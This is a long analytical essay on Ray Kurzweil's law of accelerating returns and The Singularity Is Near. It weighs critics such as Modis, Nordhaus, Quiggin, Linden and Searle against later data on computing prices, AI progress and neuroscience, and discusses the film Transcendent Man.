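Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* (2003) announced that the two men would debate the law at a conference at Stanford. In his replies, Kurzweil said that transistor counts are too narrow a measure because designers also make chips faster in other ways, such as having a chip do several operations at once. He preferred to measure how much computation a dollar buys, and argued that the growth was exponential whatever the exact doubling time.

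That is a good answer to the figures on transistors, but it does not fully answer Tuomi's other point, that computing power has no single measure. A machine that is a thousand times faster at one task may be only ten times faster at another, and a chart that runs from census tabulators to personal computers has to leave out such differences. The error is small next to a gain of trillions of times, so nobody seriously doubts the general trend. It matters much more for the claim that doubling times were shrinking, which depends on the exact slope in each period.

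The two also disagreed about why the trend is so regular. Kurzweil thinks it reflects the nature of evolution. Many others think the industry keeps to the schedule because it expects to. Mollick (2006) observes that academics and journalists treat Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies set their production goals by it. Tuomi rejects both explanations and attributes the rapid growth to unusual economic conditions, in which chip makers could sell almost anything they made.

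### Computing since 2001

A double exponential can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential in old data, but their forecasts soon diverge. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing power per dollar should have grown about 1,550-fold between 2015 and 2025.

Actual growth has been far slower. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024 it estimated that performance per dollar for the leading AI chips was improving by about 30 percent a year, a similar rate, which amounts to about a 14-fold increase in a decade. AI developers also gained speed by using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Epoch found that this makes the same hardware about ten times as fast on average, but developers can't repeat the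 gain many times. Even with this gain included, growth falls well short of Kurzweil's curve.

The doubling time has therefore risen back to about what Kurzweil's chart showed for the first half of the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar still grows exponentially, at a rate very few other products have ever matched, but the growth rate itself is no longer rising.

Kurzweil thought that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips as the next paradigm. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but the processors that run AI are still mostly flat silicon. Much of their advantage comes from doing thousands of simple calculations at the same time.

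The investment part of the law has held up better, because companies have spent heavily on computing. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train the largest AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year, many times faster than the price of computing has fallen. Most of the difference comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. But in Kurzweil's equations, higher spending should also make the amount of computing a dollar buys grow faster, and this has not happened.

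In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, while chip density had kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. In Kurzweil's model, growth is proportional to the resources that people put in, so chips should have been improving 18 times as fast.

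These results fit the case that Kurzweil left out, where p is below 1. When discoveries get harder to make, even ordinary exponential growth takes exponentially growing effort. Moore's law then seems to depend more on growing budgets than on its own past progress. Kurzweil could reply that a single paradigm inevitably needs more effort near the end of its S-curve. But Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine, and a decline of about 5 percent a year in the American economy as a whole.

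### Modis and the S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting consultancy, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for an academic journal and became one of his most persistent critics. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. A population of rabbits in a fenced field grows exponentially only until it runs short of grass.

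Kurzweil had already considered the objection that exponential growth ends, as it does when a rabbit population runs out of resources. He accepts that every paradigm levels off, but argues that technology does not run out of resources, because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new ideas. He agrees that physics limits how much computation matter can do, but does not expect this limit to constrain growth for a couple of centuries.

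Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. In his model, the small curves get longer until the middle of the large one and shorter after that. So a worker who loads boxes at a computer factory and notices that product names change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology is 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same observation as a sign of acceleration.

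Modis also tries to estimate how much growth is left. An S-curve becomes clearly distinguishable from an exponential at about 13 percent of its ceiling, so a trend that is only beginning to slow has roughly a sevenfold increase still to come. If the slowing hasn't begun, sevenfold is only a minimum. Modis sets a maximum of about fourteenfold by claiming that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches a tenth or so of its final size. Computers are a clear counterexample, since they were already essential to banks and the space program in 1970, and their performance per dollar has since risen more than a millionfold.

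His own forecasts show how hard it is to find a ceiling in advance:

- He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold after 2012. Intel's Poulson, a server processor released that year, had 3.1 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor released in 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many.
- He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent, and would stop at 33 percent outside America and Europe within ten years. More than 90 percent of American adults are now online, and so were about two-thirds of the world's people by 2022.
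- He fitted an S-curve to US economic output and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. On such a curve, the yearly increase in dollars shrinks after the midpoint, but output rose by more in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten years before, which admittedly included a severe recession.
- He used US oil production as a model S-curve. Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production, which had been falling for most of the time since 1970, rose to a record.

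The oil example supports Kurzweil's reply almost perfectly, since a new method took over when the old one was running out. But no law guaranteed that shale would work, and supersonic airliners show that a new method can fail to catch on. Modis is right that there are ceilings, though they are often further away than they look, as Kurzweil says. To judge how close a particular technology is to its ceiling, a forecaster has to study that technology.

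### The chart of milestones

The price of computing cannot show that all change is accelerating, so for this claim Kurzweil relies on lists of the most important events in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the first stone tools, farming, printing and the computer. His chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shorten toward the present.

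Modis had collected most of these data himself, and he is frank about their faults. Only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. One had come without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. He grouped the 302 events he gathered into 28 clusters. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

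Modis turned the dates into a measure of change by assuming that all 28 milestones were equally important and defining importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A shorter gap therefore means a larger change, and the resulting curve contains no information about change beyond the dates themselves.

Modis suggests, in an afterthought to his own paper, that the dates may also be crowded together because people know more about recent events and find them more important. An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years.

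Suppose a historian with this bias names three important events from the last ten years, three more from the rest of the last hundred, three more from the rest of the last thousand, and so on. The gaps between events will shrink toward the present. The same would happen in a list written in any century, with the shortest gaps always just before the date of writing. The milestones follow this pattern closely. From the Big Bang to 1995, each is on average a little less than half as old as the one before it.

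Kurzweil replied that he had used lists from many sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that the lists agree about the trend. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it does not remove a bias that the compilers share because they were all writing in the same few decades.

Some of the acceleration is certainly real. Hundreds of thousands of years passed between the control of fire and the first farms, but only about ten thousand between the first farms and the steam engine. Forgetting could not plausibly account for that difference. But the bias most affects the last century or two, the period that matters for a forecast. John McCarthy's list of household inventions suggests that daily life changed faster between 1890 and 1930 than in the following decades, and nothing in the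 chart refutes this.

The chart also fits Kurzweil's law less well than it appears to. If the gaps between milestones halve each time, growth is hyperbolic, which Kurzweil rejects in the appendix to his book. When Modis projected the trend by halving each gap, the next five milestones fell in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the amount of change became infinite about a year later.

Modis preferred a bell-shaped curve on which the rate of change had peaked in the 1990s. It put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. Neither curve predicted its date well, since it came at least a decade later than the other curve projected and several years before 2033. Modis now expects the next milestone in about 2050, and Modis (2026) still holds that complexity is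 close to its maximum. The series can't settle the argument, because it has gained only one event in thirty years and Modis decides what counts as an event.

### From computing to all technology

Kurzweil writes that the law applies to "all of technology," but nearly all his measurements come from computing, communications and similar fields. In 2013 Nagy, Farmer and colleagues published a broader test, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including many chemicals as well as energy sources and computer hardware. They then fitted several rules to the data up to various past dates and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

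One of the rules was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage every year. In another, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's rule made the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially.

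This is good evidence that exponential improvement is common outside computing. But it supports a much weaker law than Kurzweil's, because the rates differ widely. The cost of a transistor fell by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year, the cost of solar panels by about 10 percent, and the cost of many chemicals by only a few percent. After inflation, coal costs about as much today as it did more than a century ago. Long records also tend to exist only for products that succeeded, so the sample probably makes progress look more regular than it is. And if Wright's explanation is correct, costs fall because people make more of a product, so progress will slow when the market stops growing.

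DNA sequencing, one of Kurzweil's favorite examples, has advanced less regularly than he suggested. He was right that the Human Genome Project would speed up enough to finish on time, although critics had calculated at the start that it would take thousands of years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. But a large part of the fall came in the few years after 2007, when laboratories adopted new machines, and progress was much slower after 2015.

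The law was least accurate about the economy. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that the underlying rate of economic growth would double about every decade. He mocked official forecasts for assuming steady growth of 3.5 percent a year. By his reasoning, American growth should have reached about 14 percent a year by 2021. It averaged about 2 percent over those two decades, so even the forecasts he mocked were too high. He also half-jokingly promised readers that they would collectively gain $40 trillion if everybody understood his essay, because share prices ought to triple. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 40 percent by late 2002 and did not triple until 2021.

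In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus explains how computing could improve so fast without speeding up the whole economy. He argues that the effect on growth depends on how easily cheap information can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, people will spend a growing share of their money on computing, and overall growth will speed up. Otherwise, computing will become a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, and the slower parts of the economy will limit overall growth. Free computing would make it easier to design a house, for example, but the owner would still have to pay for the land, the bricks and the bricklayers.

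Nordhaus derived seven tests from this argument, such as whether productivity growth is rising and whether a growing share of income goes to capital instead of labor. Most were negative, and in the few that were positive, the trends were so slow that the economy would not reach the threshold for many decades. His data come from before the spread of systems such as ChatGPT, which can replace people in some kinds of skilled work where earlier computers could not. If AI and robots came to replace most labor, including research and bricklaying, his model would predict much faster growth. The falling price of computation does not show whether machines will be able to do that work.

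## The Singularity Is Near (2005)

In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), Kurzweil tried to explain how cheap computing would lead to intelligent machines. He estimated how much computing power a human brain has and when that much would be cheap. Somebody would still have to work out what the computers should do, and he argued that scientists would soon understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. He predicted that people would gradually merge with the resulting machines, and he set the date of the singularity at 2045.

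### The argument

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what holds the most complex information. In the first four, this is atoms and molecules, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up," as intelligence spreads beyond the Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers. As in Henry Adams's phases and Toffler's waves, the present falls just before a great change. The epochs do not imply a date for that change, so the timetable depends on the rest of the book.

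Kurzweil's timetable starts with hardware. He estimates that a computer needs 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does. To get there, he scaled up estimates for the parts of the brain that researchers understood best. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had calculated that a computer could match the retina's image processing with about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this processing, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil chose the higher figure of 10^16 to be safe.

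These calculations assume that the cortex, which Kurzweil calls the least understood part of the brain, needs no more computation per gram or per neuron than the retina or the cerebellum. But if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he expected, even an estimate ten times too low would push the predicted date back by only a little over three years.

Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected $1,000 to buy the same computing power by about 2020, and thought the software needed to match human intelligence would take about ten years longer.

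Kurzweil wanted to get the software by reverse engineering the brain, working out how it functions by examining its parts. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen regions. One of his main examples is neuroscientist Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, which reproduces what each region does to a sound without simulating every neuron. It could pick out one speaker from background noise, which earlier speech recognition systems could not do. Kurzweil thought that in the 2020s billions of "nanobots," robots the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its details from inside. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, by 2029.

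Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it, partly because they can copy what they learn. One of his companies spent years teaching a computer to recognize speech and could then copy the result to any other computer in seconds, whereas a person who learns French can't transfer that knowledge to a friend. In a Q&A on the book's website, he adds that machines will be able to redesign themselves faster and faster, until people without enhancements can no longer follow.

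Human-level AI is the main part of what Kurzweil calls the robotics revolution, which overlaps with revolutions in genetics and nanotechnology. He expected the genetics revolution to peak in the 2010s and to overcome most major diseases by methods such as switching off individual genes and growing organs from a patient's own cells. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. Tabletop machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nanobots in the blood would destroy germs and correct errors in DNA. Kurzweil cites the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas's design for artificial red blood cells. Someone who replaced a tenth of their red blood cells with these could stay underwater for four hours.

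In the 2020s the same nanobots would begin to assist the brain with memory and the senses, and later with reasoning. By the 2030s the artificial part of a person's thinking would outweigh the biological part. Scientists would also learn to upload a person by the end of the 2030s. This would take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more than matching a brain's general abilities, because the copy would have to capture the details of one person's neurons and connections. But Kurzweil thought gradually merging with machines mattered more. He wrote that there would be no old Ray and new Ray, "just an increasingly capable Ray."

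### The arithmetic of 2045

Kurzweil chose 2045 because the artificial intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today." In the book, this refers to all the computing power the world buys in a year, for about $1 trillion. AI Impacts' outline of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, gives the same interpretation. Some summaries instead apply the comparison to a $1,000 computer.

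| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Thousands of dollars spent in a year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Computing power bought in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| All human brains (10^10 people at 10^16 each) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Computing power bought, relative to all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil projected that in 2045, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined, and the world's yearly spending on computing would buy a billion times that.

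The figures are not entirely consistent. A few pages earlier, Kurzweil expects $1,000 of computing to match a thousand human brains by 2030, which is 10^19, a hundred times the figure in the table. He also expects it to overtake all human brains combined by 2050 rather than the mid-2040s, and the formula he fitted to historical prices gives about 2049. Computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months to rise from 10^17 to 10^26 in thirteen years. Kurzweil does allow that specialized chips and spare capacity on the internet could raise the early figure to 10^20, in which case doubling every eight months would be enough.

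The threshold of a billion is a matter of judgment. Kurzweil writes that equality with human brains, in the early 2030s, will not be a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but he does not explain why a millionfold advantage would fall short. The choice between a million and a billion hardly matters at his rates of growth, because a thousandfold increase takes four to seven years. Graphics chips, however, have improved more slowly, doubling about every two and a half years, and at that rate the same increase takes 25 years.

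A billion times as much computing power does not produce a billion times as much intelligence. A weather service whose computers become a thousand times faster can forecast perhaps a few days further ahead. Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough, so he wrote at length about the brain's software, but he based his date for the singularity on hardware alone.

Prices have also fallen much more slowly than he expected. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 sequel for *The Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion at the time of the review. Despite this 4,000-fold improvement, $1,000 bought only about one two-hundredth of a brain's computing power, four years after Kurzweil expected it to buy all of it. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* finds a similar shortfall in Kurzweil's own data and gives 10^15 to 10^16 computations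 per second per $1,000 as the most likely range for 2045. Even at 10^16, a trillion dollars would buy the equivalent of a billion brains, or a tenth of humanity.

### The reviews

Many reviewers enjoyed the book without believing its conclusions. The physicist Paul Davies, writing in *Nature*, called it a "breathless romp across the outer reaches of technological possibility" and advised readers to take it with a huge dose of salt. Like Modis, he objected that exponential growth never lasts. Kurzweil had answered this in the book with a calculation by Seth Lloyd of MIT, who found that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. This limit leaves plenty of room for growth, but the calculation does not show that engineers will find a way to achieve that growth or that anyone will fund the work.

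Janet Maslin of *The New York Times* found the book "startling in scope and bravado," but thought much of it was unrealistic and that Kurzweil paid more attention to good outcomes than to risks. In *The Boston Globe*, the novelist Anthony Doerr called it "surprisingly elaborate, smart, and persuasive." The publisher's selection of reviews, Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, includes Maslin's compliment without her criticism and omits "surprisingly" from Doerr's. The *Financial Times* review, which the *Los Angeles Times* reprinted as *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, was more critical and called the metaphor of a singularity "singularly unhelpful" to ordinary people.

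In *The Singularity Is Far*, his review of the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Kurzweil as a humane idealist and the text as "occasionally even wise," but disagreed about the date. He has since changed his mind about the timing. In September 2026 he wrote that the singularity seemed to have started already, though it was "wildly unevenly distributed." Tabarrok (2026) quotes the passage in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson still unloaded the dishwasher, but did not expect that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He concluded that if he had seen the latest news twenty years earlier, he would have taken it for the start of a singularity. His claim is about what AI can do, and does not imply that people are about to merge with machines, which Kurzweil expected by 2045.

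### Quiggin on the demand for computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin took only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law seriously, and he considered what would happen to the economy if Kurzweil was right about computers. He thought progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. In *Singularity draft review* (Quiggin, 2005), he remarks that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. While he waited, he could have downloaded many other books in minutes.

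Quiggin expected computing to become about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and he saw much the same two possibilities that Nordhaus later tested. Computers might do mostly what they already did and add less and less to economic growth, or digital methods might take over one industry after another, each of which would then improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it was not quite Kurzweil's singularity.

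The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is one, a lower price leaves total spending unchanged. If the price falls by a factor of a thousand, spending on computing halves with an elasticity of 0.9, doubles with 1.1, and rises about thirty-two-fold with 1.5. Ordinary steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was a little above one and suggested it might stay there if many problems resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power.

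Quiggin republished the review twice in late 2026. The subtitle of the October version, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), compares superhuman AI to fusion power and puts it twenty years away. In November he added an introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), which applies the argument to the companies building data centers for AI. In his view, AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality. Otherwise it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found the second outcome a little more plausible but wrote that nobody can tell for sure.

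The November version is much more careful than the October subtitle, and the framework usefully separates what AI can do from what people will pay for it. But an elasticity describes how buyers respond when the same product gets cheaper. An AI model that can do work earlier models couldn't is partly a new product, so spending may rise even if the price of computation stays the same. The elasticity of the past few decades therefore may not predict future spending well.

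### Data, insight and the brain's complexity

Brain scientists mostly objected to Kurzweil's timetable for software. In 2011 the neuroscientist David Linden wrote that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight." Linden agreed that data might be growing exponentially but thought insight grew only linearly. Genome sequencing, for example, had become enormously faster and cheaper, while the understanding of genetics had advanced slowly. He also thought the spaces in the brain were too small for nanobots to move through.

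Kurzweil had already responded to this in the book, arguing that working models of brain regions had soon followed the data, and that a region can be simpler to describe than the neurons in it. A computer has billions of transistors, each with complicated physics, but a programmer can learn what the machine does from a few pages that list its instructions.

The comparison overlooks that engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the transistors, whereas nobody designed the brain to be easy to understand. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods of brain research on a simulation of a simple 1970s microprocessor running video games such as *Donkey Kong*. They had perfect data on all of its roughly 3,500 transistors, far more than anyone has for a brain. The methods revealed plenty of patterns but not how the chip processes information,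 which is strong evidence for Linden's distinction between data and insight.

In 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, made a broader case with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *MIT Technology Review*. They described a "complexity brake," in which each further step in understanding a natural system gets harder because it requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write human-level software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and they did not expect scientists to have that understanding by 2045.

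Kurzweil replied that software also improves exponentially. He cited a test problem in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Computers solved it about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware became about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 43,000. The example shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips. But linear programming has a clear standard for a correct answer, and nobody had a comparable measure of progress toward understanding thought. The complexity brake also fits Bloom and colleagues' evidence that research in many fields takes more and more effort.

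Kurzweil also answered Allen and Greaves with an argument about the genome, over which he had already quarreled with the biologist PZ Myers. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information. Because so much of it repeats, Kurzweil estimates that it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, and that about half of this describes the brain. A compact design can produce a large brain by repetition. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the pattern recurs billions of times. In a 2010 talk, Kurzweil estimated that the brain's design amounts to about a million lines of code.

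PZ Myers responded with a blog post titled "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain." He argued that a brain's design cannot be read directly from the genome, which specifies proteins and helps control when cells make them. A brain develops through a vast number of interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings, and anyone who wanted to derive it from the genome would have to simulate them all. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed this. He planned to study the brain itself, and used the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains.

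Kurzweil had a point about the amount of inherited information, if one takes the machinery of the cell and the laws of chemistry as given. But a short description can be very hard to discover. The formula for the Mandelbrot set fits on one line and produces a shape with endless detail, yet someone with only the picture could search for years without finding the formula. Kurzweil's forecast depended on scientists decoding the brain within about twenty years, and the size of the genome is very little evidence that they could.

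### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle doubted that a computer could have a mind, however well it performed. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, yet he does not understand a word. Since a computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He used this argument against Kurzweil's previous book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in The New York Review of Books in 1999.

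Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor. The whole room could understand Chinese, just as a person understands English even though no single neuron does. He added that Searle's reasoning would also prove that people understand nothing, because their brains merely manipulate chemicals. Searle's answer to the first point is that the man could memorize the rule book and leave the room, so that he is the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics respond that the memorized program might amount to a second mind in the man's head that does understand Chinese.

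This dispute does not affect the forecast that machines will match human performance, because Searle allows that the room gives perfect answers. It matters a great deal for uploading, because if Searle is right, an uploaded person could talk and behave exactly like the original without experiencing anything, and the family would have no way to find out. Kurzweil agrees that no objective test can settle whether something is conscious. His gradual route does not avoid the problem, since a machine would be doing all the thinking by the end.

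### The timing and the method

Kurzweil was largely wrong about how AI would be built. The leading systems are artificial neural networks, made of simple units with adjustable connections. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data, using a program that adjusts the connections a little at a time to improve the results. The brain inspired the original idea, and studies of animal vision influenced an important design for recognizing images, but the methods that produced ChatGPT did not come from brain scans.

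Brain mapping is still at a much earlier stage. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. By the mid-2020s no one had built an effective model of a whole human brain or used nanobots to scan one from inside, so Linden, Allen and Greaves were right about the pace of neuroscience.

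But Allen and Greaves shared Kurzweil's belief that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. This understanding turned out to be unnecessary, because developers can train a network without knowing how it will solve a problem. Kurzweil came closer to seeing this than his critics did. He had worked for decades on systems that learn to recognize patterns, and he describes how his company's speech recognizer learned from thousands of hours of recordings. However, he expected the best new learning methods to come from studying the brain.

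Kurzweil's timing for AI looks much better. He predicted human-level AI by 2029. That date has not arrived, but by late 2026 AI had already transformed programming and mathematics, far sooner than many of his critics had expected.

This was not pure luck, because his method for setting the date partly worked. At 10^16 calculations per second, a brain performs about 10^25 calculations in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. AI therefore became broadly capable at about the time developers could afford to train a network with as much computation as a brain performs by age thirty, on Kurzweil's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, since training a network is not much like growing up, but it suggests estimates of the brain's computing power can be a rough guide to when AI will arrive. Kurzweil was wrong about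 the price. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, and huge budgets made up for slow growth in the amount of computation $1,000 could buy.

The genetics and nanotechnology forecasts have fared worse. In the essay *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil expected people to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. Scientists have since developed drugs that silence genes and treatments that edit them, but most major diseases remain, and American life expectancy rose only from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024. The plan for merging people with machines depends on nanobots, so progress in AI so far gives little support to that part of the forecast for 2045, though it could give more if AI greatly speeds up research in biology and engineering, as Kurzweil expects.

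The difference in method also weakens one of Kurzweil's reasons for optimism. He thought that with machines modeled on human brains and merged with human bodies, ours would be "still a human civilization," and that AI would reflect our values because it would be part of our society. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil examined the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but neglected those of AI. A network trained on human writing absorbs a great deal from people, including much that is cruel or dishonest. Developers have to train it further to behave well, and their methods are still unreliable.

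## Transcendent Man and the comparison with religion

The filmmaker Barry Ptolemy considered *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most profound books ever written. He followed Kurzweil around the world for two years, and his documentary, *Transcendent Man*, premiered at New York's Tribeca Film Festival in April 2009. The film deals as much with Kurzweil's fear of death as with his forecasts. Critics had already compared the singularity to religious hopes, and the film gave them more material for the comparison.

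### The film

In the opening scene of *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil describes thinking about his own death. He says the feeling is so sad and lonely that he can't bear it: "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die." He hopes that medicine will conquer aging within his lifetime, and he takes about 200 supplement pills a day to stay alive until then.

Much of *Transcendent Man* is about Ray Kurzweil's father, Fredric, a conductor and music teacher who fled Austria in 1938 and died of heart disease in 1970, when Ray was twenty-two. Kurzweil's mother says on camera that Fredric was never around. In *The Immortalist*, a review for *Science*, Shermer (2011) concludes that Kurzweil never really knew the man he misses.

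Kurzweil wants to bring back his dead father, Fredric. He keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that nanobots would collect from the brains of people who knew him. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thinks the result would be "more like my father than my father would be" if he had lived. In the late 2010s Kurzweil had a simple first version made, a chatbot that answers questions with sentences from Fredric's writings. Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, describes the chatbot in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023).

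The plan follows from Kurzweil's self-described "patternist" view that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in some other material. But most of Fredric's pattern is gone. DNA does not record memories, and identical twins share their DNA without being the same person. An AI would have to guess at everything Fredric never wrote down or told anyone, and nobody alive could check the guesses.

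Several critics appear in the film. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT observes that Kurzweil starts from steps and principles of extrapolation that everybody accepts but reaches conclusions that nobody accepts. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, accepts the growth curves but sees no sign of the technology needed to bring back the dead. He calls Kurzweil a "modern-day prophet" who is wrong. William Hurlbut, a Stanford physician and practicing Christian, believes that people conquer death spiritually. Chuck Missler, an evangelical radio host, expects his own generation to see Armageddon.

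None of them argues with Kurzweil face to face. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* considers this the film's main fault and calls the film entertaining but "too starstruck and reverent." The reviewer also wanted somebody to ask Kurzweil whether his father's death had anything to do with his certainty that the singularity would come in time for him. Reason's *Briefly Noted* had the opposite complaint, that the film has too much psychology and too little technology. Shermer admired the film but found it sad. A guest blogger on MIT Technology Review's site, whom Kurzweil's son had invited to a screening, called it brilliant.

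An edited film may not show how its subjects felt. At a New York screening in 2011, an audience member asked Kurzweil why it hurt him when people called him a crackpot, referring to a scene in which he appears sad during a radio call-in show. Kurzweil replied that the film "didn't show my actual reaction."

### The Rapture and older myths

In February 2005, seven months before *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the *Boston Globe* columnist Alex Beam described Kurzweil's singularity as "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture." Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will take the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind to suffer.

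Readers of science fiction already knew the joke. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes "the Rapture for nerds" from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, credits MacLeod with the first use. Stross and Doctorow used a later version, "the rapture of the nerds," as the title of their 2012 comic novel. In MacLeod's novel the nerds are right, and their uploaded minds turn out to be conscious, although people usually quote the phrase to dismiss the singularity.

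The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil only in part. His singularity has no judge and does not reward belief, since a cure for aging would work on skeptics too. But his readers do have to live long enough to benefit. In an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Doctorow compares this to a religion in which people who stay pure will live to see their souls leave their bodies. He admits that he can't tell whether belief in the singularity is spiritual or technological. Kurzweil knew he might look like a street preacher, and his book includes a photograph of him wearing a cardboard sign that reads "The Singularity Is Near."

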